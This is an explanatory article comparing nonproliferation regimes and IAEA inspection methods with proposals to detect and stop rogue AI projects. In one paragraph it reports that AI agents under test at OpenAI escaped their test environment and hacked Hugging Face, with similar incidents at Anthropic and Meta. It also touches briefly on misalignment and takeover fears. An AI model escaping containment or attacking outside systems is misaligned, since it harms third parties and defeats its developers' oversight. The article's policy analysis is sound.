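# What Nuclear and Bioweapons Nonproliferation Teaches About Stopping Rogue AI Projects

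## What is a secret weapons programme, and what would a rogue AI project be?

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the hands of states and groups that do not have them. Governments pursue it through treaties, inspections, export controls and intelligence work, and sometimes through sanctions or force. The hardest cases are secret programmes, in which a state hides weapons work from inspectors and other states. Since 2023, some AI researchers, company heads and officials have proposed applying this experience to AI. They reason that if governments ban or limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development, somebody will be tempted to continue, and others will need a way to detect the work and intervene. A rogue AI project is an organised effort by a state, firm or group to build dangerous AI in breach of a law or agreement.

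Syria offers a nuclear example. In the 2000s, long after promising not to build nuclear weapons, it put up a building at Deir ez-Zor, in its eastern desert, without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Israeli aircraft destroyed the building in 2007, and the agency later judged it very likely to have been a secret reactor. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote in *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone* (Hindustan Times) that Syria's new government had agreed to let inspectors in and that the two sides had settled the matter, almost two decades after the bombing.

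### The treaties and the bodies behind them

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has two classes of member. The five states that tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and keep the right to civilian nuclear power. They must also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, measurements and inspections covering nuclear material. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material from which it considers that a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to the safeguards agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA can inspect, ask questions and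 report a state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force its way into a site or punish anyone. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Members may leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its members from having any biological weapons. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban depends on purpose because biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both civilian and weapons purposes. The same culture of anthrax bacteria, for example, can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectorate. A small office in Geneva collects voluntary yearly reports, and a member that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the Security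 Council. Diplomats spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a total ban with a permanent staff of inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives declarations from members, oversees the destruction of old stocks, and inspects ordinary chemical plants whose products could go into weapons. A member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. On paper this is the strongest tool in any of these treaties, but no member requested one in the convention's first twenty-five years.

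All three treaties rely on the UN Security Council to act when a member cheats. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. Since 2004, its Resolution 1540 has also required all states to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But any of the five permanent members, which are also the five states the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto a decision. This matters for AI because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work, both hold a veto.

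### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a very long list of numbers, called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. In training, software shows the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The software repeats this over trillions of words, and then over exercises in mathematics, programming and other tasks.

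The developer needs specialised chips for this, usually thousands, and enough electricity to run and cool them. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that has become the standard for comparison, draws up to 700 watts. The developer also needs a lot of data and researchers who know how to keep a long training run from going wrong.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For most current models a rule of thumb gives the total:

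training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights used at each step and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six is the sum of two operations per weight for the model's prediction and about four for calculating the corrections. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the company built on V3.

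FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and H100-equivalents measure how fast a set of chips can perform them. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. At 40% of that maximum, a thousand H100s would need about four months to perform the operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, and sixteen would need about twenty years. Lower-precision arithmetic might halve both times.

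This is why proposals for limiting AI usually contain a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which an agreement's rules apply. Scher and colleagues propose banning both training above 10²⁴ FLOP and keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored sites. The worry then is that someone will run a hidden data centre, a site with AI chips that its owner has not declared to the body entitled to know about it. Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and better algorithms and data keep increasing what a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute.

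### Why some people want a limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at about human level across all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI much more capable than humans at all of them. Most proposals for a halt start from the fear that such a system would be misaligned, meaning it would pursue aims its makers did not intend, and too capable for anyone to correct. Scher and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour emerges from training, and that nobody can reliably tell from its weights why it acts as it does or set its goals by hand. If AI systems took over AI research, they say, capabilities could advance greatly within months or a few years, before anyone had solved misalignment. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI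 outperforms people at every task.

A person can want a limit without believing any of this, for example out of concern about mass unemployment or terrorism. Many people want no limit. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports a split within the industry, with executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX asking for a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

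### Three kinds of rogue AI project

A secret AI project run by a state is the kind of rogue project most like a clandestine weapons programme. The state controls the territory, can turn inspectors away, and can use its intelligence services to hide the project. It may also have signed the agreement it is breaking, as Syria had.

A firm that defies its government is in a much weaker position, because the government has police and courts and can cut off the electricity. A recent American case shows some of that power, though it fell well short of defiance. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* If the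 government quietly backed the firm, other countries would be facing a state project under a company's name.

A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation or a sect, has no territory and usually can't afford thousands of chips. It would probably have to rent or smuggle computing power, or start from published or stolen model weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use "rogue actors" mostly to mean such people, but they worry largely about terrorists using capable AI to make a bioweapon or attack a power grid. Rules against using a dangerous model may do little to stop someone from building one, and vice versa.

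The definition does not cover states that refuse to sign. Israel never joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons. Likewise, a country that stayed outside an AI agreement would not be breaching it, and might not accept the word "rogue". Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to draw in nearly every country and to suppress dangerous AI development in the rest.

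Newspapers also use "rogue" for an AI system that acts against its own operators, which is different from any of these projects. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta as AI models going rogue. OpenAI had lost control of a test and was not hiding a forbidden project, so the obvious remedy is better containment and monitoring by the developer. The managers of a rogue AI project would be acting deliberately, and would hide from inspectors if there were any. The two problems are still connected, because the fear of losing control of a far more capable system is the main reason people propose banning such projects.

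### Who drew the comparison

The idea of international control over a dangerous technology goes back at least to the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. Current proposals to apply it to AI date largely from 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues wrote in a company post that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect any effort above a certain level of capability or computing resources. A few weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create it.

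Two longer proposals followed in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They reject the usual comparisons of AI with electricity or the printing press, which they say miss the security stakes, and compare it instead with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They liken AI chips to uranium, as a scarce input that governments can track. They want model weights guarded as secrets, and they want AI companies to refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA-synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers, and do not ask them to stop.

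The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would have everyone stop. It resembles the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which ban those weapons for all members, while the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues is closer to the NPT, which lets a fixed group of states keep nuclear weapons. People who agree that AI is like a weapon of mass destruction can therefore disagree almost completely about what to do.

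By September 2026 the comparison had reached heads of government. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a call for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement) and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) identifies the IAEA as the model behind it. Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower proposal to the Security Council. He suggested starting with bans that every country can support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building verification systems at the same time, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation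 on frontier AI* (2026).

### No treaty yet

At the end of November 2026, no treaty limited AI development. The leaders' call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it neither sets up an agency nor specifies thresholds. The United States and China did not sign it. At their own summit that month, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, though The Tribune's commentary points out that they have no shared definition of an incident. The most widely signed text is the Delhi Declaration of February 2026, with 88 signatories. According to Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), the last twelve countries, including the United States, signed only after negotiators added a clause making it voluntary.

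The news from November supports the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The US treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns military use and doesn't limit what anyone may build. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* records that Guterres, at a summit in Barbados, was still asking governments to begin discussions on a common framework for AI risks. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training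 its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* makes clear that the company imposed this delay on itself, so it could reverse the decision without breaking any agreement.

The European Union's AI Act and California's rules for frontier developers require testing, reporting or disclosure, and a firm could break those rules today. Neither limits how capable a model may be. For now, then, a "rogue" project is one that would violate the kind of limit that MIRI and others propose, if governments adopted it.

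## How do nuclear inspectors look for hidden work?

A state that has signed the NPT and wants a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so enrichment plants increase that share. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants chemically extract it from the spent fuel. The state can take this material from a plant that inspectors already visit, or build a plant they don't know about. It can also combine the two, for example by removing spent fuel from a declared reactor and extracting the plutonium in a secret workshop.

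Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mostly monitored plants that states had declared. It then discovered that some states under full safeguards had been doing nuclear work at undeclared sites, and it spent the rest of the decade acquiring ways to look for such sites.

### What the state declares

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons, a state places all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities under safeguards. It sends the IAEA an initial list of this material and then reports every change, such as a shipment, a delivery or a loss. For each plant, it also fills in a questionnaire on the layout, the flow of material and the operator's bookkeeping. It must give the agency the first details of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, which Syria failed to do at Deir ez-Zor. Inspectors then visit during construction to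 compare the building with the drawings, because an extra pipe is much easier to spot before the concrete is poured.

To report all this, a government has to know what its companies and laboratories hold. According to the *Safeguards annual report 2025* (2025) from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, every holder of civil nuclear material must by law keep accounts of it. The holders include universities and small businesses as well as the big reprocessing and enrichment plants.

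The ordinary agreement has gaps. Its full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they do not apply to mines or ore processing. More importantly, a declaration can be accurate about everything it lists and still leave something out. Safeguards officials call the accuracy of a declaration its correctness and whether it includes everything its completeness, which is much harder to check.

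### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors can't track every gram, so the agency plans its work around significant quantities. Besides the 8 kg for plutonium, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets a figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For uranium below 20%, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the uranium further before making a bomb.

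Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*.

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This agrees with Grossi's warning, which Newsday (2025) reported, that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs. The same 265 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched reactor fuel would count as only three and a half significant quantities.

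Ten significant quantities do not equal ten bombs, though, because the agency's figure allows for material that a state would lose in manufacturing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* disputes the common description of the figure as the minimum a bomb needs. Some critics think the agency has set it too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for a 20-kiloton bomb, somewhat larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima. A state with little technical skill would need about 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and a very skilled one would need about 3 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium. If those numbers are right, a skilled state could make two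 bombs from one significant quantity of plutonium. But smaller thresholds would require more inspections, and inspectors at the largest plants cannot meet even the present one by accounting alone, as the next example shows.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts. The table's right-hand column lists the detection goals the agency has traditionally used to decide how often to inspect.

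| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds or unused mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so a well-prepared state might finish the metal parts before an inspector noticed that anything was missing. But the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary workshops and has the bomb's other components ready. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

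### Why accounting alone fails at a large plant

At an ordinary power reactor, accounting is mostly counting. Fuel comes in solid assemblies, and an inspector can count them and use a radiation detector to check that none is a dummy. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are more difficult, because there the material is a gas, a liquid or a powder, and some of it sticks to the pipes. The operator has to weigh it and analyse samples. At intervals, usually once a year, the plant takes stock and closes its books:

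material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements, the difference would be zero unless somebody had lost or taken something. Real measurements have errors, so the difference is almost never zero, and the inspectors have to decide whether it is larger than those errors would explain.

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA has traditionally expected operators of such plants to account for their plutonium to within 1%. At Rokkasho's design capacity, a 1% error would be about 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

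If 80 kg is the standard deviation, a statistical measure of spread, then a plant's records will be off by more than 80 kg in roughly one year in three even if nobody has taken anything. Inspectors can't raise an alarm every time. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years, they have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. Someone who took 8 kg, or one significant quantity, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. About 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, would have to go missing for the chance of detection to reach 95%.

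Balancing the accounts every month helps somewhat. A month's throughput is about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. By the same test, inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing if 8 kg disappeared in a single month. This overstates their chances, because it ignores errors in measuring the material still inside the pipes and tanks. But a patient operator could take less than a kilogram a month, which the glossary calls "protracted diversion". Measurement errors also don't necessarily cancel out over the year. A scale that reads slightly high in January will probably still read high in December, so its errors add up.

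A state can also falsify its records. The IAEA plans for several methods of concealment, including overstating shipments and waste, understating production, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors therefore measure some of the material themselves and compare their results with the operator's. A large gap would reveal the fraud, so the state has to keep its false figures close to the true ones. It can also take material without falsifying anything, but only as much as ordinary measurement error will hide.

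### Seals, cameras and visits

Because accounting leaves so much room for error, inspectors try to make it difficult to move material without being seen. They put tamper-indicating seals on containers, valves and doors, and they place cameras over storage ponds and along the routes by which material could leave. If a seal is intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement without opening the container. They call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to measure the material again, and they may not be able to find it. DiCarlo (2026) said in *Remarks to the Security Council on Non-Proliferation* that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities.

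On a routine visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and measure some of the material, check the seals and collect the camera recordings. They make some visits at random and at short notice to keep operators from hiding evidence beforehand. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and ran nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples.

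Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field during the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). That averages about ten days per location, though a large reprocessing plant takes far more time than a university laboratory. Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* reports that about 250,000 significant quantities of nuclear material were under safeguards.

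The agency's workload seems to be growing faster than its inspection effort. Nuclear Engineering International also reported over 14,000 days in the field for 2023, when the agency covered just over 1,300 locations. Days in the field are a rough measure, because remote cameras and better instruments can replace some visits, but the agency still has to choose where to spend its time.

The IAEA decides where to look by working out how each state could get a bomb's worth of nuclear material, which it calls a "significant quantity". IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that analysts list each state's technically plausible routes, including those through secret plants, and estimate how long each would take. They don't judge whether the government wants a bomb. With help from national experts, they have defined a model secret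 plant with standard processing times, so that different analysts should reach similar estimates for the same country. A route of two years or less counts as near-term, and one of five years or more as long-term. Inspectors most often check short routes and those involving separated plutonium or enrichment.

By mid-2025 the agency had applied the newest version of this method to 45 states, all of which it already considered free of signs of secret work. The method shifts attention towards the most sensitive activities. The agency had to keep within its existing resources, and the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell for almost all of these states.

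### Getting into undeclared places

Inspectors on routine visits normally see only agreed points in declared plants. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must also describe its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even if it involves no nuclear material), every building on its nuclear sites, and its factories for equipment such as parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

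Inspectors can then ask for "complementary access" to check these descriptions, which lets them enter even buildings with no declared nuclear material. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but sometimes as little as two hours if they are already on site. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* lists 183 such visits among that year's 3,011 field verifications, or about 6%.

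The protocol gives inspectors only limited access. They need a specific reason to visit a place the state has not listed, and they may take environmental samples there. The state is allowed to hide commercial or military secrets from them. If it cannot grant access to an unlisted place, it has to try to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. According to the IAEA, 144 states had a protocol in force by the end of June 2025, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Brazil, which enriches uranium, was one of the 47.

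In a state without the protocol, the agency can still ask for a special inspection, even at an undeclared location. The ordinary agreement allows one when the state's information and explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency has to consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the IAEA's board can declare the matter urgent and order the state to comply. If it still refuses, the board can report it to the Security Council.

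The agency has almost never used this power against a reluctant government. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, after its revolution, to clear up what the old regime had done. The agency demanded one in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. It did not demand one in Syria, although it spent years asking for access to sites there. The agency has held back partly because a special inspection looks like an accusation, and a refusal publicly shows the limits of its power. This restraint may have made matters worse, since special inspections would carry less stigma if the agency used them regularly.

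### What a speck of dust can reveal

Once inside, inspectors can use a very sensitive test for traces of nuclear work. Enriching uranium or cutting up spent fuel releases particles too small to see, which settle on floors, ledges and ventilation ducts and are hard to remove completely. Since the mid-1990s inspectors have wiped such surfaces with small cotton cloths and sealed the cloths in bags. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and a network of national laboratories then search the cloths for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

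The technicians measure the isotopes in a single particle with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. If an enrichment plant has declared that it makes only fuel with 4% uranium-235 and a particle from its floor contains 20%, either the declaration is wrong or the particle came from somewhere else. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature, so its presence indicates that the uranium has been in a reactor. The mix of plutonium isotopes shows roughly how long the fuel was in a reactor, and fuel that came out early suggests weapons use.

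Given enough plutonium, the laboratory can also work out when somebody separated it from the spent fuel. One isotope, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium that has already built up, which restarts the clock. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, then approximately:

years since separation = 14.35 × log₂(1 + R)

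If a sample has one americium atom for every ten of plutonium-241, R is 0.1 and the plutonium was reprocessed about two years ago. This estimate assumes that reprocessing removed all the americium, and it ignores americium's much slower decay. A state that has declared a single round of reprocessing will have trouble explaining samples with three different dates.

The particles are better evidence of what somebody handled than of where or why. Second-hand equipment or a technician's shoes can bring contamination from another country. The state therefore gets a chance to explain the particles, and the dispute can last for years. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) still reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at three locations, which it linked to a programme from the early 2000s and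 before. Inspectors also need access to take swipes, so a state that keeps them out, or demolishes the building and removes the soil before they arrive, may leave them with nothing to test.

### Satellites, trade records and spies

To use any of these methods at a secret site, inspectors first have to know where to go. Some clues come from commercial satellite images. The agency acquired more than 2,800 of them in 2025, according to Xinhua, and its analysts look for new construction, security fences, cooling equipment and unusual traffic. Inspectors have had to rely mostly on such images in North Korea, where they have been unable to carry out any safeguards since April 2009. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) describes how the agency used images and public information to follow continued work at the Pyongsan uranium mine and its processing plant.

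Analysts can infer something about a site from satellite images of its roof, steam and lorries, but they can't measure enrichment that way. A centrifuge hall can also be small and underground. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that Grossi told the Security Council "nothing replaces access", after explaining that his staff had seen no sign of repairs at Iran's bombed facilities.

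Inspectors also look for clues in trade records. States with an Additional Protocol report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and the agency can ask the buyer's government to confirm that the goods arrived. If a country reports selling centrifuge components to a state that has declared no enrichment, analysts can investigate the discrepancy. Some companies also voluntarily pass on suspicious enquiries. Dual-use goods are harder to interpret. A secret programme needs vacuum pumps, strong steel and electronic controls, but so do many factories, so an order for them proves little by itself. A state may also make the parts at home, or buy them through front companies in countries that report nothing.

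The agency has no spies, so it depends on member states for secret information. They may share intercepted messages, documents from a defector, or satellite images better than any the agency can buy. This can save years of searching, but the governments with the best intelligence usually have a strong interest in the result. Their information can also be false. In March 2003 the agency found that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Governments may also withhold information to protect a source or a military plan. The United States briefed the agency on the Syrian reactor in April 2008, seven months after Israel had destroyed it. Inspectors therefore check tips against other evidence, such as purchase records, photographs or swipe samples.

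### What the agency concludes each year

At the end of the year, a team of specialists for each state puts all of this together, and the agency publishes a conclusion whose wording depends on how much it was allowed to see. Grossi's figure of 179 states matches the summary of the agency's statement for 2025 in Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

| Type of state | Conclusion for 2025 | States |
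|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| The same agreements, evaluation still under way | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
| The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow | 5 |
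| India, Israel and Pakistan, with safeguards on particular items only | Those items remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Minimal-activity states still using an old exemption | None | 11 |
| NPT members with no safeguards agreement in force | None | 3 |

The statement dealt with Iran separately, and in October 2026 Grossi said the agency still could not verify that no material there had been diverted.

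For the 95 states in the second and third rows, the agency's conclusion covers only "declared" material, not "all" material. The agency says that the material it knows about is where it should be, but it gives no assurance that there is no secret plant. In most of these countries there is no particular reason to suspect one, and the 63 are states where the agency has not finished checking.

For the 75 states in the top row, the agency also concludes that there is no undeclared material. Officials call this the "broader conclusion", and the agency first drew one in 1999. To draw it, IAEA staff must have found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. This is a judgement from the absence of warning signs, so its value depends on how likely the agency would have been to notice them. A well-hidden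 workshop in a country on good terms with its inspectors would produce no such signs.

The agency draws no conclusion about the 11 states because they still have an exemption dating from 1974. It allowed a state that said it had little or no nuclear material to put off sending its opening list, and the agency gave up its right to inspect in the meantime. In 2005 the board decided this was a weakness and rewrote the exemption, but each state has to accept the change. According to the IAEA, Saudi Arabia gave up its exemption in 2024.

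## What exposed the secret nuclear programmes of the past?

The diplomats who designed comprehensive safeguards around 1970 did not expect inspectors to hunt for secret plants. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*, governments assumed until the late 1980s that a state that cheated would take material from a declared plant. They expected national intelligence services to notice if a state built something entirely separate.

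The table lists seven secret projects. "Exposed" gives the year specific evidence became public or reached the IAEA, although intelligence services sometimes knew earlier. Historians and inspectors worked out the starting dates afterwards, and some could be wrong by a year or two.

| Project | Secret work began | Exposed | What exposed it | Delay (years) | What inspectors later confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
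| Israel, Dimona reactor | 1958 | 1960 | American intelligence | 2 | Nothing; Israel never accepted IAEA inspection there |
| South Africa, bombs | 1974 | 1977 | A Soviet satellite, which spotted a test site | 3 | The full programme, after the government's own disclosure in 1993 |
| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | A defector and intelligence reports, after a lost war | 9 | Enrichment and bomb design, 1991 |
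| North Korea, undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | Inspectors' samples | 3 | A false declaration, but not the amount |
| Iran, enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | An opposition group, possibly after American intelligence | 17 | Undeclared enrichment, 2003 |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | 6 | "Very likely" a reactor, 2011 |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence | 3 | An unfinished plant, 2009 |

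Israel broke no treaty at Dimona, but it hid the project. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* dates the CIA's first special estimate on the reactor to 8 December 1960. By then American officials knew that Israel was building a reactor, but not that its secret deal with France included a plant for extracting plutonium.

### Iraq: a secret programme next door

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors and found none missing. Iraq had meanwhile secretly begun to enrich uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that some of this work took place in buildings next to the declared ones. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings.

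Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was the calutron, a machine that turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. The paths of the lighter uranium-235 atoms bend more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them, partly because they need so much electricity. Western analysts who thought about Iraqi enrichment were mostly looking for centrifuges.

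After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council's ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere in the country, which no safeguards agreement allows. That June a defector told American officials about the calutrons, and intelligence services tracked the equipment as Iraq moved it. On 28 June inspectors arrived at a military base near Fallujah and photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme nine days later. In September another team found documents on bomb design, and Iraq held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to hand the documents over.

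Even with these powers, inspectors did not discover everything. Iraq did not admit until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had fled to Jordan, that in 1990 it had planned to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors were checking. Baker reports that Iraq cancelled the plan because allied bombing had accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed.

### North Korea: plutonium with the wrong dates

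American satellites had photographed the nuclear site at Yongbyon since the early 1980s, so intelligence services knew about the reactor there. But they could not tell from the images how much plutonium North Korea had extracted from the reactor's fuel.

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, more than six years after the country joined the NPT. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took swipes and samples in the reprocessing building, and laboratories dated the plutonium by its americium content. The results pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that supposedly came from the same fuel.

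North Korea is the best example of inspectors catching a state in a lie through their own measurements. But the inspectors could not tell from their samples whether it was hiding a few grams of plutonium, consistent with a laboratory experiment, or several kilograms, enough for a bomb. To find out, the IAEA needed to examine the rest of the waste. In February 1993 American officials showed the agency's board satellite images of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that seemed to contain it, one of them under fresh earth. The agency then demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused.

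### Iran: Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group usually gets the credit for exposing Iran's enrichment programme. Baker is more persuaded by analysts who argue that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA.

Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003 and found large underground halls for centrifuges. Iran had a defence for not reporting the plant earlier, because it had not yet accepted the rule that a state must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older rule, it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Better evidence of a breach came from Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran kept sampling teams out for months and renovated the building, but laboratories found enriched uranium in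 swipes that inspectors took there in August. Some of it had probably arrived on second-hand parts, as Iran said, but by that autumn Iran had admitted to testing centrifuges with uranium at the workshop and to an enrichment programme that dated back to 1985.

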